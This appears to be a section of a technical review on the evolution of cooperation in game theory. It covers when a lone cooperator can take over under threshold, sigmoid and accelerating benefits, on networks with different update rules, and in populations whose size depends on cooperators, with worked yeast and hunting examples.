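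| Group size | Highest barrier allowed | Rounds needed for ρ_C > 1/N | Barrier with ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | more than 7 | 22% |
| 4 | 46% | more than 3.9 | 32% |
| 5 | 51% | more than 4 | 39% |
| 10 | 64% | more than 5.4 | 59% |

The barrier rises with group size, but so does the limit, and groups of four need a little over half as many rounds as pairs. The number of rounds needed rises again beyond four, to about 12 for groups of 30. The advantage of larger groups depends on a contribution being worth as much to each member of a large group as to each member of a small one. If a contribution instead produces a total of 3 for the members to divide, groups of four need more than 2.25 rounds, groups of five more than 4, and groups of ten more than 20.

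### Benefits that appear only at a threshold

Pacheco and colleagues study groups in which cooperation produces nothing unless at least M members cooperate. Once they do, the contributions of the k cooperators, c each, are multiplied by F and divided equally among all n members, so each receives kFc/n. In one of their examples, three people are in a boat and two must row.

A lone rower in this boat wastes its effort. If one person is already rowing, a second rower gains if F exceeds 1.5, while a third gains only if F exceeds 3. In an infinite population, rowing dies out from any starting share if F is below 2.25. If F is between 2.25 and 3, there are two mixtures at which rowers and passengers earn the same. At F = 2.7, for example, rowing dies out from any share below 39%, and from any higher share the population settles at 94% rowers. If F is above 3, there is only one such mixture, and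 rowers take over from any share above it.

A lone rower's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N only if F is above 3.6, at which point the barrier is 26%. This is stricter than the one-third law, because the largest gain goes to the second rower and the third gains much less. In general, the condition for Pacheco and colleagues' game is

F > n²(n + 1)/[(n − M + 1)(n + M)].

The right-hand side equals n if M = 1, the ordinary public goods game, and is larger for every higher threshold. A threshold of this kind removes the benefit from groups with few cooperators and adds nothing elsewhere, so it can only harm a newcomer. In one of Pacheco and colleagues' examples, with n = 10, M = 5 and F = 12, an infinite population moves towards full cooperation from any share of cooperators above the barrier, but selection favours a lone cooperator only if F exceeds 12.2. For ρ_C to exceed ρ_D, F must be greater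 than n whatever M is, because the comparison uses only the benefit of full cooperation.

Threshold games explain how cooperation lasts better than how it starts. *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* (Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm, 2022) gives an example in which eight people can join a hunt and four are enough. Hunters earn 2 if the hunt succeeds and −0.5 if it fails, while those who stay behind earn 3 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. In a large population with random groups, hunters can persist once they are common enough. But the weighted sum of the gains from hunting rather than staying behind is −10.5, so a single hunter is less likely to take over than a neutral newcomer.

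Kristensen and colleagues propose that kinship got cooperation past the barrier. Early humans lived mostly among relatives, so cooperators tended to play with other cooperators, and cooperation could invade. When people later interacted more with strangers, cooperation survived in games where it could persist without kinship. In other games it disappeared, and a small increase in interaction with relatives would not have brought it back. Kristensen and colleagues assume an infinite population, in which chance can't take a lone cooperator past the barrier. In a finite population, interaction with relatives could lower the barrier that chance has to overcome.

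### Whether real benefits accelerate

Benefits can't accelerate for ever, and real ones may accelerate only at first. A sigmoid (S-shaped) benefit rises slowly when there are few cooperators, then steeply, and then levels off. Archetti (2014), in *Stable Heterogeneity for the Production of Diffusible Factors in Cell Populations*, argues that molecules shared by cells normally give this kind of benefit. One of his examples is the growth factors that cancer cells produce, which help a tumour expand and, like the yeast's sugar, also benefit cells that don't produce them.

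Archetti models the benefit with the Hill equation, which biochemists use to describe how a response depends on concentration. He notes that biological responses generally rise slowly at low concentrations and steeply at intermediate ones. In his simulations of 900 cells on a grid, producers and non-producers coexist over a wide range of costs if the benefit is sigmoid. Diminishing benefits allow coexistence only under narrow conditions, and benefits proportional to concentration never do. How the molecule's concentration falls with distance makes little difference. The effect of the benefit's shape helps explain why earlier simulations disagreed. One group found no coexistence because it assumed proportional benefits, while István Scheuring found it with diminishing benefits in cells arranged along a line.

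Producers can coexist with non-producers even when a lone producer would have no advantage, as a calculation for a well-mixed population shows. Suppose that groups of 20 cells share a molecule that provides no benefit with fewer than ten producers, a benefit of one half with ten, and the maximum benefit of 1 with more. At a cost of 0.1, producers die out if they start below 38% of the population and settle at 62% if they start above it. The benefits for 1 to 20 producers add up to 10.5, so a single producer has an advantage only if the cost is below 0.05. The limit is the same for a benefit that rises to 1 in equal steps, and for any curve that is symmetrical about its midpoint, because the benefit such a curve lacks at low counts, compared with equal steps, equals the extra benefit it provides at high counts. A benefit that switches on fully at five producers raises the limit to 0.076, and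 one that switches on at 15 lowers it to 0.029. The S shape thus lets an existing mixture persist at a higher cost, but helps a lone producer only if the steep part comes early.

The evidence that tumour cells share such a benefit is indirect. Archetti's model uses an S-shaped curve and varies its steepness, without fitting it to the growth of a particular tumour. Predicting whether a mutant producer would spread would require measuring cell growth at many concentrations of the growth factor, as Gore and his colleagues did for yeast and sugar. They found that, from the start, each addition of sugar raised growth by less than the last, so shared molecules don't all follow the same curve. Hauert and colleagues mention enzymes whose reaction efficiency rises faster than their concentration, which would make the benefit accelerate.

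Kristensen and colleagues report that the benefits of cooperative hunting typically rise roughly sigmoidally with the number of hunters. Pacheco and colleagues report that in several species the meat per participant is lowest at intermediate group sizes. Where this average rises with group size, an additional hunter adds more than the existing average. Researchers disagree on whether the pattern remains after subtracting the energy spent on the hunt.

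The positions hunters take may matter as well as their number. *Evolutionary games in the multiverse* notes that some Etosha lionesses consistently take the same position, on a flank or in ambush, and that hunts succeed more often when lionesses are in their preferred positions. The same conditions apply if groups form at random, because one can average over the possible arrangements, but they no longer apply if lionesses choose their partners.

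In *Adaptive Evolution of Cooperation through Darwinian Dynamics in Public Goods Games*, Deng and Chu (2011) let individuals vary how much they contribute. With proportional benefits, the stable outcome is to contribute nothing. With a threshold, contributing exactly the required amount is stable but fragile, because individuals who contribute nothing can invade. A sigmoid benefit can support a robust outcome in which individuals contribute more than half of their maximum.

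### Coordination problems and dilemmas

Accelerating benefits arguably replace the problem of cooperation with an easier one rather than solving it. At ω = 1.5, a member of a five-player group does best to cooperate if at least two others do. The members only need to agree to cooperate, and once they have, nobody gains by stopping. Hauert (2005) calls this case a coordination problem in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, an online guide to the model. Pacheco and colleagues call the lionesses' hunt a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

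These games can still be called social dilemmas. Peña and Nöldeke (2023), in *Cooperative dilemmas with binary actions and multiple players*, define a social dilemma as a game with at least one evolutionarily stable outcome that doesn't give the population the highest possible average payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation suffers from both fear (a lone cooperator loses) and greed (defecting gives a higher payoff when others cooperate). The snowdrift game has only greed and the stag hunt has only fear. Fear is enough to keep a population in full defection, which is stable although everyone would be better off cooperating.

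The trap is more serious under natural selection than among people who can talk to one another. Animals and cells with fixed strategies can't agree to switch together, and the first cooperator in the five-player example still loses 0.4. The fixation probability measures how likely its descendants are to become numerous enough by chance to benefit from one another. But the objection is right that a game in which acceleration helps is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because acceleration helps only by making cooperation the better choice in groups that already have enough cooperators.

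Selection can also favour a lone cooperator in games that are not pure coordination problems. Suppose each member of a group of five receives 4 if at least two members cooperate, and cooperating costs 1. A lone cooperator loses 1, the second cooperator gains 3, and each further cooperator loses 1, so the game has both fear and greed. In a large population, cooperators die out if they start below 8% and settle at half the population if they start higher. The benefits for one to five cooperators add up to 16, more than the required 15, so ρ_C exceeds 1/N. But the benefit of full cooperation is only 4, less than the required 5, so ρ_D exceeds ρ_C.

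## When the count is taken among neighbours

So far, groups have formed at random, so cooperators have been no more likely than others to be grouped with cooperators. But offspring often stay near their parents, and people copy those around them. Cooperators then mostly meet other cooperators, so a benefit that rises with the number of cooperators nearby goes mainly to those who produce it.

### How neighbours become alike

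In one model, everyone in a large network has k neighbours and plays the donation game with each of them. When an individual dies, a neighbour's offspring takes its place, so parent and offspring live side by side and share a strategy. As this repeats, more neighbours descend from a recent common ancestor. For weak selection and a network without triangles, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, calculate that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates with probability [1 + (k − 2)x]/(k − 1), and a defector's neighbour with probability (k − 2)x/(k − 1), where x is the fraction of cooperators in the population. With four neighbours each and 10% cooperators, the probabilities are 40% and about 7%, compared with 10% for both in a well-mixed population.

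When the benefit of a cooperative act rises with the number of cooperators nearby, the most valuable acts take place inside clusters of cooperators, where most of the recipients also cooperate. If the benefit depends instead on the number of cooperators in the whole population, it is the same inside a cluster as outside.

Living among cooperators is not enough, however, because neighbours also compete. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site in proportion to their fitness. When a cooperator and a defector compete for the site, each has k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them. It therefore gains b more than the defector from its neighbours and loses kc more by cooperating, so selection favours cooperation if b > kc.

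Under pairwise comparison, an individual compares its payoff with a neighbour's and may copy that neighbour's strategy. The two competitors now play with each other, so the defector receives b from the cooperator and gives nothing back. This cancels the cooperator's extra b, so the cooperator's payoff is lower by kc, however large b is. Birth-death updating, in which a fit individual reproduces first and its offspring replaces a neighbour, has the same effect. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that under this rule selection never favours cooperation on such networks, however the cooperators are arranged at the start.

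### Payoffs that follow the neighbourhood

Szolnoki and Chen (2018), in *Environmental feedback drives cooperation in spatial social dilemmas*, simulated a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs R and T both rise with local cooperation. Each player's R (initially 1) or T (initially T_0) is multiplied by 1 + αn_C/G, where G is the number of players in its neighbourhood, including itself, and n_C is the number of cooperators among them. The feedback strength α ranged from 0 to 10. The populations had 100,000 to a million players, who updated their strategies by pairwise comparison on a square lattice, a random network with four neighbours each, or a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many neighbours.

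In a well-mixed population the multiplier is 1 + αx for everyone, and defectors take over at any α. On all three networks, stronger feedback led to more cooperation. With strong feedback, cooperators could take over at temptations where they would have died out under fixed payoffs.

The payoffs on the square lattice show why. Take T_0 = 1.2, with S and P equal to 0:

| Total payoff | Fixed payoffs (α = 0) | Strong feedback (α = 10) |
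|---|---|---|
| Lone defector among cooperators | 4.8 | 43.2 |
| Cooperator next to it | 3.0 | 27.0 |
| Each of two adjacent defectors | 3.6 | 25.2 |
| Cooperator next to one of them | 3.0 | 27.0 |

With or without feedback, a lone defector earns more than its neighbours, so one of them copies it. With fixed payoffs, the resulting pair still earns more than the cooperators around it, and defection keeps spreading. With strong feedback, each defector lowers payoffs in the other's neighbourhood, and the pair earns less than the cooperators next to it, so one of the two soon switches back. Lone defectors therefore wander through the lattice, and their number falls only when two of them meet, which makes the last stage very slow. In one simulation with T_0 = 0.8, cooperators advanced faster in the half of the lattice with feedback, but the half without it reached full cooperation first.

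Szolnoki and Chen's simulations do not measure fixation probabilities, and feedback of this kind puts a lone cooperator at a greater disadvantage. The cooperator earns nothing from its four defecting neighbours, while each of them earns 1.2 from it without feedback and 3.6 with α = 10. Selection is strong in these simulations, so a lone cooperator would almost always disappear. The feedback helps cooperators only once there are enough of them to form clusters.

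In Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025), *Coevolutionary dynamics of feedback-evolving games in structured populations*, individuals interact only with neighbours, but their actions all improve or degrade one shared environment, and the payoffs reverse when it is depleted. If the game in an intact environment is a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rises and falls in endless cycles, whatever the number of neighbours.

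### Pairs that earn more when both cooperate

The smallest local count is the number of cooperators in a pair. In *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions*, each pair plays one of two donation games, depending on what the two players did last. If both cooperated, an act of cooperation yields b_1, and otherwise it yields a smaller benefit b_2. Two players who keep cooperating therefore earn b_1 − c each, while a defector who exploits a cooperator receives only b_2. In Xu and colleagues' model, the defector would also receive the higher benefit.

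Write Δb for b_1 − b_2. Under death-birth updating on a large network with k neighbours each, *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* gives the condition for ρ_C > ρ_D as

b_1 > kc − Δb(k − 1)/2.

With 100 neighbours and c = 1, a fixed benefit has to exceed 100. If mutual cooperation raises the benefit by 1, b_1 has to exceed only 50.5. This small increase matters because a cooperator receives the extra Δb from every cooperating neighbour, and there may be dozens. The rest of the benefit counts only once in the comparison, because a cooperator has only one more cooperating neighbour than its competitor. The threshold for ρ_C to exceed 1/N is higher, at b_1 > 67, because that condition gives more weight to low frequencies of cooperators, where few neighbours cooperate.

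Reversing the switch, so that mutual cooperation leads to the poorer game and exploitation to the richer one, would raise the threshold for ρ_C > ρ_D from 100 to 150.5. The game that follows mutual defection has little effect.

Games can also switch for reasons unrelated to behaviour, such as the seasons. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, find that only the average game matters in that case. Suppose that everyone has four neighbours and the benefit is 5c half the time and 2c the other half. If the seasons determine the benefit, its average of 3.5c is below the required 4c, so selection opposes cooperation. If pairs instead get 5c after mutual cooperation and 2c otherwise, selection favours cooperation, because b_1 then has to exceed only 0.75c.

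Switching can also favour cooperation under pairwise comparison, where a fixed benefit never does. With k neighbours, ρ_C > ρ_D when Δb > 2c, whatever the value of k, and ρ_C > 1/N when Δb > 3kc/(k + 1). The second threshold is 2.4c with four neighbours and approaches 3c as k grows. Since 3c is also the limit for a large well-mixed population, switching can favour cooperation without a network. A Δb of this size makes the game a stag hunt, and the network lowers the Δb needed for ρ_C > 1/N.

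Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, derive the condition for ρ_C > 1/N on any network under death-birth updating. On a scale-free network, switching with Δb = c lowers the benefit that the donation game requires from 9.92c to 6.84c. In the snowdrift game, however, switching raises the requirement. Zhang and colleagues give these values for two kinds of network with very many members, again with Δb = c:

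| Network | Donation game, fixed benefit | Donation game, switching (b_1) | Snowdrift game, fixed benefit | Snowdrift game, switching (b_1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling fan (a hub joined to many linked pairs) | 8.0c | 5.6c | 1.13c | 1.52c |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | 2.5c | 1.92c | 0.89c | 1.07c |

In the donation game, the lower benefit after one-sided cooperation reduces only the defector's payoff. In the snowdrift game it also reduces the lone cooperator's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that switching inhibits cooperation in the snowdrift game, but they compare it with a game that always yields b_1. On the ceiling fan, b_1 = 1.52c means that b_2 is 0.52c, and their average is 1.02c, below the 1.13c that cooperation requires when the benefit is fixed. Switching therefore makes cooperation harder than always having the higher benefit would, but easier than always having the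 average.

For a fully connected population, their formula gives b_1/c = −N + 1 + (N + 1)Δb/(3c). Putting the payoffs into the exact weak-selection condition for a well-mixed population shows that this value is a maximum, although they treat it as a minimum. With N = 100 and Δb = 4c, b_1 must stay below 35.7c for selection to favour cooperation. This is because a defector has one more cooperative partner than a cooperator does, and higher benefits make that extra partner more valuable.

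### Public goods in overlapping groups

In Wang and Su's public goods games, each individual forms a group with its neighbours and also plays in the groups its neighbours form. Under pairwise comparison, selection favours cooperation if the multiplication factor r exceeds τ(1)/Υ(1). τ(1) depends on how long ago neighbours had a common ancestor, and so on how often one of them contributes while the other does not. Υ(1) measures how much more of the public goods the cooperator in such a pair receives. Under death-birth updating, τ(2) and Υ(2) measure the same things for individuals two steps apart.

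Wang and Su trace the advantage of these games to two sources. The first, which they call self-reciprocity, is the share of its own contribution that a cooperator gets back. It helps only if competitors belong to different groups. The clearest case is a star network, with one hub and many leaves. Each leaf plays in a group of two with the hub and in the hub's group, which contains everyone. Under death-birth updating, the leaves compete with one another for the hub's place. They all receive the same return from the large group, so it cancels out, just as a population-wide benefit does. A cooperating leaf makes the same contribution to each group and gets back r/2 of that contribution from the small one, so it does better than a defecting leaf if r > 4, however many leaves there are. In a fully connected network all groups are the same, so the returns from all of them cancel.

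The second source is clustering, meaning that an individual's neighbours are often neighbours of each other. Clustering helps mainly under death-birth updating, where competitors are two steps apart and the games also extend two steps. On a square lattice with eight neighbours each, r must exceed about 5.79 for groups of nine, compared with 9 in a large well-mixed population with random groups of nine.

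These thresholds can still be high. For an alliance network of 16 tribes in New Guinea, with 7.25 neighbours on average, the threshold for r is between about 13 and 17, depending on the update rule and how payoffs are added up. Cooperation does worse in the pairwise donation game. On networks of three to eight individuals, selection never favours it under pairwise comparison or birth-death updating, and on more than half of these networks selection cannot favour it under death-birth updating either.

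### Accelerating benefits on a network

Wang and Su's benefits are proportional to the number of contributors. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, let them accelerate or diminish by a synergy factor ω. Their structure is a hypergraph, a network whose links can join more than two individuals, and each individual belongs to k fixed groups. For groups of three under death-birth updating, in a large population with weak selection, ρ_C exceeds 1/N if

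b/c > 36k²(2k − 1) / {(k + 1)[ω²(4k² + 3) + ω(8k² − 6) + 3(2k − 1)²]}.

Here b is the total benefit that a group's first cooperator produces. As k grows, the right-hand side approaches 18/(ω² + 2ω + 3), the condition for random groups in a well-mixed population. The thresholds for b/c are:

| Synergy factor ω | Two groups each | Four groups each | Well-mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.22 | 3.59 | 4.24 |
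| 1 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 2.18 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 1.22 | 1.64 |

Belonging to only two groups lowers the threshold by 24% when ω = 0.5, by 33% when benefits are proportional and by 43% when ω = 2. Local structure and acceleration therefore reinforce each other, because the third cooperator in a group adds the most when benefits accelerate, and cooperators on the network are much more likely than defectors to have two cooperating companions. When 10% of the population cooperates and everyone belongs to two groups, Sheng and colleagues' formulas imply that both companions cooperate in 38.5% of a cooperator's groups and 1.8% of a defector's. In a well-mixed population, the figure would be 1% for both.

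Sheng and colleagues also state that the threshold is higher for groups of three than for pairs at any ω. Their formulas support this only if acceleration is moderate. In the well-mixed limit, the threshold for pairs is 6/(ω + 2), and groups of three have the lower threshold when ω is above about 2.3. At ω = 3, the threshold is 1.2 for pairs and 1.0 for groups of three.

Real populations contain groups of different sizes. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) mix pairs and groups of three, each with its own synergy factor. If benefits diminish in one kind of group and accelerate in the other, full cooperation and a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors can both be stable in a large well-mixed population, which does not happen when all groups are the same size. The starting share of cooperators then determines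 which outcome the population reaches.

In the network simulations by Llabrés and colleagues, a quarter of the games are three-player games with ω = 1.5, and the rest are two-player games with ω = 0.5. In a large well-mixed population with these values, cooperators can spread when rare if b/c exceeds 2.18 and take over if it exceeds 2.67. The weak-selection threshold for a lone cooperator, which Llabrés and colleagues do not calculate, is 2.34.

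Their simulations on regular hypergraphs, where everyone belongs to the same number of groups, closely follow the well-mixed results. On scale-free hypergraphs, cooperation spreads at lower benefits, most easily if the first cooperators, 5% of the population, occupy the hubs. If they occupy the least connected positions, cooperation needs higher benefits than in a well-mixed population. Cooperation also spreads more easily if the hubs for pairs are also the hubs for groups of three. These results show the level cooperation reaches from a sizeable start, not a lone cooperator's chance of taking over.

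### How the update rule changes the answer

Sheng and colleagues find that regular structure always helps cooperation, while Llabrés and colleagues find that it makes almost no difference. The results differ mainly because the first study uses death-birth updating and the second uses pairwise comparison. With proportional benefits in groups of three, a cooperator gets back b/3 from its contribution and gives b/3 to each companion, so its net cost in each group is c − b/3. This is a donation game, so the earlier rules apply. Under death-birth updating, selection favours cooperation when b/3 exceeds k(c − b/3). Under pairwise comparison, selection never favours cooperation while the net cost is positive, so b must exceed 3c, as in a large well-mixed population.

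The conditions for ρ_C > 1/N on large regular networks show how much depends on the rule:

| Game | Death-birth | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game, four neighbours, fixed benefit | b > 4c | Never |
| Donation game, four neighbours, benefit rises by Δb after mutual cooperation | b_1 > 4c − 1.08Δb | Δb > 2.4c |
| Proportional public good, four groups of three each | b > 2.4c | b > 3c |

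Which rule fits a species depends on whether neighbours compete for sites left empty by deaths, or whether individuals copy or displace those next to them. Benefits, costs and the number of neighbours alone are not enough to predict the outcome of a fixed-benefit game.

Sheng and colleagues consider individuals who copy the more common strategy in a group more than in proportion to its share of the members. This conformity lowers a lone cooperator's chance of taking over and raises the benefit it needs, while a preference for novelty does the opposite.

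The simple formulas also require a network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours or groups, and a population much larger than that number. Wang and Su and Zhang and colleagues avoid both requirements by calculating the ancestry of every pair or trio of individuals on a given network. All of these conditions assume weak selection. The more general rule in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs* also assumes it, and combines a game's payoffs with coefficients that depend only on the network and the update rule.

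Cooperators can also stay together without a fixed network. Pires and Broom model individuals who share a home site and sometimes visit neighbouring sites, and everyone present at a site plays one game together. If communities hardly mix, selection favours cooperation over a wider range of rewards and costs than in a fully mixed population, especially when few individuals live at each site. Much of this advantage remains when neighbouring communities mix more.

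## When cooperators enlarge the population

Every condition so far assumes a fixed population size, but some cooperative acts change it. Bacteria that release a molecule for scavenging iron, for example, may allow more cells to live in the same place. If cooperators and defectors benefit equally from the extra room, it cancels when their payoffs are compared, as any population-wide benefit does, and defectors still reproduce faster than cooperators at every moment. Even so, a lone cooperator among defectors may be more likely to take over than a lone defector among cooperators, because a population of defectors is smaller.

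### Why a larger population is harder to take over

Suppose that a habitat supports 90 individuals if all of them defect and 100 if all of them cooperate, and that cooperating does not reduce an individual's reproduction. Neither type has a reproductive advantage, so a newcomer's type takes over with a probability equal to its starting share. That is 1/90, or 1.11%, for a lone cooperator among defectors and 1/100, or 1%, for a lone defector among cooperators.

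The difference comes from chance, which changes a type's share less in a large population. If each generation replaces the last, a type that makes up half of a population of 100 typically gains or loses about 5 percentage points per generation by luck alone, compared with about 1.6 in a population of 1,000. A newcomer needs a run of luck to become common, so enlarging the population protects cooperators against invasion.

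Now let cooperators reproduce slightly less, by a fraction s. In Houchmandzadeh and Vallade (2012), in *Selection for altruism through random drift in variable size populations*, the first estimate of the two fixation probabilities is

ρ_C ≈ 1/N_D − s/2 and ρ_D ≈ 1/N_C + s/2,

where N_D is the size of an all-defector population and N_C that of an all-cooperator population. So ρ_C exceeds ρ_D if s < 1/N_D − 1/N_C. With sizes of 90 and 100, the cost has to be below 0.11%. At a cost of 0.05%, ρ_C is 1.09% and ρ_D is 1.03%.

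Cooperation passes only the second of the two tests here. A lone cooperator that bears any cost is less likely to take over a population of 90 defectors than a neutral newcomer, whose chance is 1.11%. It is still more likely to take over than a lone defector among cooperators, because the defector has a larger population to displace.

### How much cost chance can outweigh

Houchmandzadeh and Vallade's full model is a Moran process in which births and deaths no longer come in pairs. Births become more frequent as the number of cooperators rises, and deaths as the number of defectors rises, so the population moves between N_D and N_C. When a death occurs, a cooperator is slightly more likely than a defector to be the victim. For large populations and small costs, ρ_C exceeds ρ_D if

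N̄s < ΔN/N̄,

where N̄ is the mean of N_D and N_C, and ΔN is the difference between them. The cost multiplied by the population size has to be smaller than the relative growth that cooperators bring about. For 90 and 100, this again gives a limit of 0.11%.

Houchmandzadeh (2014), in *Noise driven emergence of cooperative behavior*, derives a condition that also covers larger costs and larger growth. It uses the Wright–Fisher process, in which the number of cooperators in one generation sets the size of the next. Cooperators have the higher fixation probability if

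2s × (average population size) < ln(N_C/N_D),

where the average runs over all shares of cooperators from 0 to 1. Chance is half as strong in this process as in the Moran process, which halves the cost that cooperators can bear. If the population size rises in a straight line with the share of cooperators and N_D is 100, the limits are:

| Size when all cooperate | Highest cost at which ρ_C > ρ_D |
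|---|---|
| 110 | 0.05% |
| 200 | 0.23% |
| 360 | 0.28% |
| 1,000 | 0.21% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% |

More growth helps cooperation only up to a point. It makes a population of cooperators harder to invade, but it also weakens the effect of chance while cooperators are spreading, so selection against them becomes more effective. Growth of about 3.6-fold is best, but even then the cost of cooperating cannot exceed 0.28% when N_D is 100, or 0.0028% when N_D is 10,000. Late growth is better than early growth because the population stays small, and chance stays strong, for longer. If the population doubled only when nearly everyone cooperated, the limit on the cost would be 0.35%, compared with 0.17% if it doubled as soon as a few did.

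### A worked case with yeast

Constable, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic noise can reverse the direction of deterministic selection*, derive the population sizes from the biology instead of assuming them. In their model, producers release a public good that raises everyone's birth rate, and crowding raises everyone's death rate. Producers have a baseline birth rate, the rate without the public good, that is lower by a fraction ε. Without a cost, a lone producer takes over with probability 1/N_D and a lone non-producer with probability 1/N_C. With a cost, the producer is the more likely of the two if

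ε < ln(N_C/N_D)/N_D.

Constable and colleagues chose illustrative values based on yeast that make invertase. A patch 67 micrometres across holds 28 non-producers or 302 producers, and they take the cost from an experiment that measured 6%. The limit is then about 8.5%, so the producers pass. Their approximation implies the following fixation probabilities:

| | Lone producer | Lone non-producer |
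|---|---|---|
| Size of the population it enters | 28 | 302 |
| Without a cost | 3.6% | 0.33% |
| With a 6% cost | 1.4% | 0.7% |

The cost cuts the producer's chance by more than half and doubles the non-producer's, but the producer's remains twice as high.

The result in this example depends on how the 6% cost is defined. The experiment measured the cost as a fraction of the yeast's reproduction rate. The model instead subtracts 6% from the baseline birth rate of 0.025 per hour. Cells in a full population of producers reproduce at about 0.27 per hour, so production lowers their actual rate by only about half a percent. If production lowered the actual rate by a fixed fraction, that fraction would have to be below Houchmandzadeh and Vallade's first estimate, 1/28 − 1/302, or 3.2%. A cost of 6% would then be too high, even in a population this small.

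### The objection that populations are large

A patch of 28 cells is tiny for microbes, and the highest cost producers can bear is inversely proportional to population size. If the patch held four times as many cells of either type, the limit would drop from 8.5% to 2.1%. Constable and colleagues accept this and expect non-producers to win in a well-mixed yeast culture.

They reply that a large population can consist of many small ones. Suppose that cells live in patches and migrate so rarely that each migrant's descendants either die out or take over a patch before the next migrant arrives. A patch of producers then has a second advantage, because it holds more cells and so sends out more migrants. Producers win if N_C ρ_C > N_D ρ_D, which doubles the highest cost at which they can win, to 17% in the yeast example. If the cost is a fraction of the actual reproduction rate, the limit rises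 from 3.2% to 6.5%, just above the measured 6%.

With the fixation probabilities in the table, a producer patch sends out about 11 times as many migrants as a non-producer patch, and each migrant is twice as likely to take over the patch it reaches. Producer patches therefore convert non-producer patches about 22 times as often as the reverse. Once a lone producer's descendants have taken over its own patch, they have about a 96% chance of taking over all the others, however many there are. A lone producer's overall chance of taking over the population is about 1.4%, compared with 0.004% for a neutral newcomer in 1,000 patches of 28 cells, so cooperation now passes the first test as well. Houchmandzadeh and Vallade find the same amplification in a row of colonies, where a lone defector's chance approaches zero as the number of colonies grows.

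In Constable and colleagues' simulations of 16 patches, producers kept their advantage at migration and diffusion rates that are plausible for yeast, but lost it when either the cells or the public good spread too easily, because the patches then behave like one large population. In an experiment they cite, non-producing yeast that started as 1% of the cells on an agar plate declined and became undetectable after about 800 generations. This result fits their model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that producers on a surface grow next to other producers and share their sugar mainly with them.

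Large populations may also go through periods when they are small. In *Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics of a Population with Randomly Switching Carrying Capacity* (Wienand, Frey and Mobilia, 2017), the number of individuals that the environment supports switches at random between 50 and 450. A strain that grows 2% more slowly than its rival and starts as half the population would take over with probability 7.6% if the environment always supported 250. According to the paper's formulas, this probability rises to 19% if switches are rare and 29% if they are frequent, because chance matters more when the population is small. But when the slower strain produces a public good, the population grows and the strain becomes less likely to survive.

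That result differs from the others because the strains start in equal numbers. A newcomer's chance of taking over depends on how many residents it faces, but a strain that starts at half the population gains nothing from this. For such a strain, a larger population only makes selection more effective. In the yeast example, producers that start as half the cells in a single patch take over with a probability of about 30%, although a lone producer does better than a lone non-producer.

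### The objection that large populations produce more mutants

A second objection is harder to answer for a single well-mixed population. Comparing ρ_C with ρ_D assumes that each type of mutant appears equally often, but Constable and colleagues note that a larger population produces more mutants. If every individual is equally likely to mutate, 302 producers generate non-producing mutants about 11 times as often as 28 non-producers generate producing ones. If cooperation has no cost, the extra mutants offset each mutant's lower chance of taking over, since N × 1/N is 1 at any population size. With a cost, defection is favoured. In the yeast example, non-producers would take over a population of producers about five times as often as the reverse.

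The advantage in a single population therefore holds only if newcomers arrive at a rate that doesn't depend on population size, for instance from outside. Dividing the population into patches helps cooperation here too, because the supply of mutants grows only in proportion to the number of patches, while a lone non-producer's chance of taking over all of them falls much faster.

Simulations in *Social evolution under demographic stochasticity* show that which social trait chance favours depends on the ratio of turnover (the rate of births and deaths) to population size, not on population size alone. A large population with high turnover can fluctuate as much as a small one with low turnover. In the yeast model, producers are about ten times as numerous as non-producers but also die about ten times as fast, because they are more crowded. The ratio is therefore the same for both, and the lone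 producer's advantage comes only from its larger starting share.

### When offspring numbers vary widely

Chance can also favour cooperators when both types have the same carrying capacity, the number of individuals that the environment can support. *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2022) studies the donation game in a population whose size fluctuates around its carrying capacity. A higher payoff gives an individual more offspring on average, but it also makes the number of offspring more variable.

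Variability in a type's numbers harms it because a loss lowers its share more than an equal gain raises it. Suppose there are 50 cooperators and 50 defectors. If the defectors increase to 60, their share rises to 54.5%, a gain of 4.5 points. If they fall to 40, it drops to 44.4%, a loss of 5.6 points. If both outcomes are equally likely, their average share is 49.5%. Defectors earn more than cooperators, so their numbers fluctuate more and this effect harms them more.

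Let δ_2 be the variance that a higher payoff adds for each extra offspring it adds on average. Under weak selection, the expected change in the share of cooperators is proportional to

c(δ_2/N − 1).

The −1 is the ordinary disadvantage of cooperating, and δ_2/N is the gain from having less variable offspring numbers. Selection favours cooperation if δ_2 exceeds the carrying capacity. This condition does not depend on the benefit b. When it holds, a higher cost makes cooperators more likely to take over, because lowering their payoff makes their offspring numbers less variable.

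The condition is hard to meet. In standard models, where individuals have one offspring at a time, δ_2 is 1, so it cannot exceed a realistic carrying capacity. Wang and colleagues simulated individuals that have litters of varying size, starting from equal numbers of the two types. With a carrying capacity of 100, their formula gives cooperators a 50.07% probability of taking over when δ_2 = 140 and 49.93% when δ_2 = 60. They ran 50 million simulations for each setting to detect such small differences. In the cases where cooperation won, a higher payoff led to fewer but larger litters.

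Wang and colleagues point to open-sea animals, a few of which may leave a great many offspring. But δ_2 measures how much variance comes from payoffs in the game, so a species whose offspring numbers vary widely does not necessarily meet the condition. In a population that is still growing slowly, δ_2 only has to exceed the initial population size. Above the threshold, the reversal also makes a snowdrift game behave like a coordination game, and vice versa.

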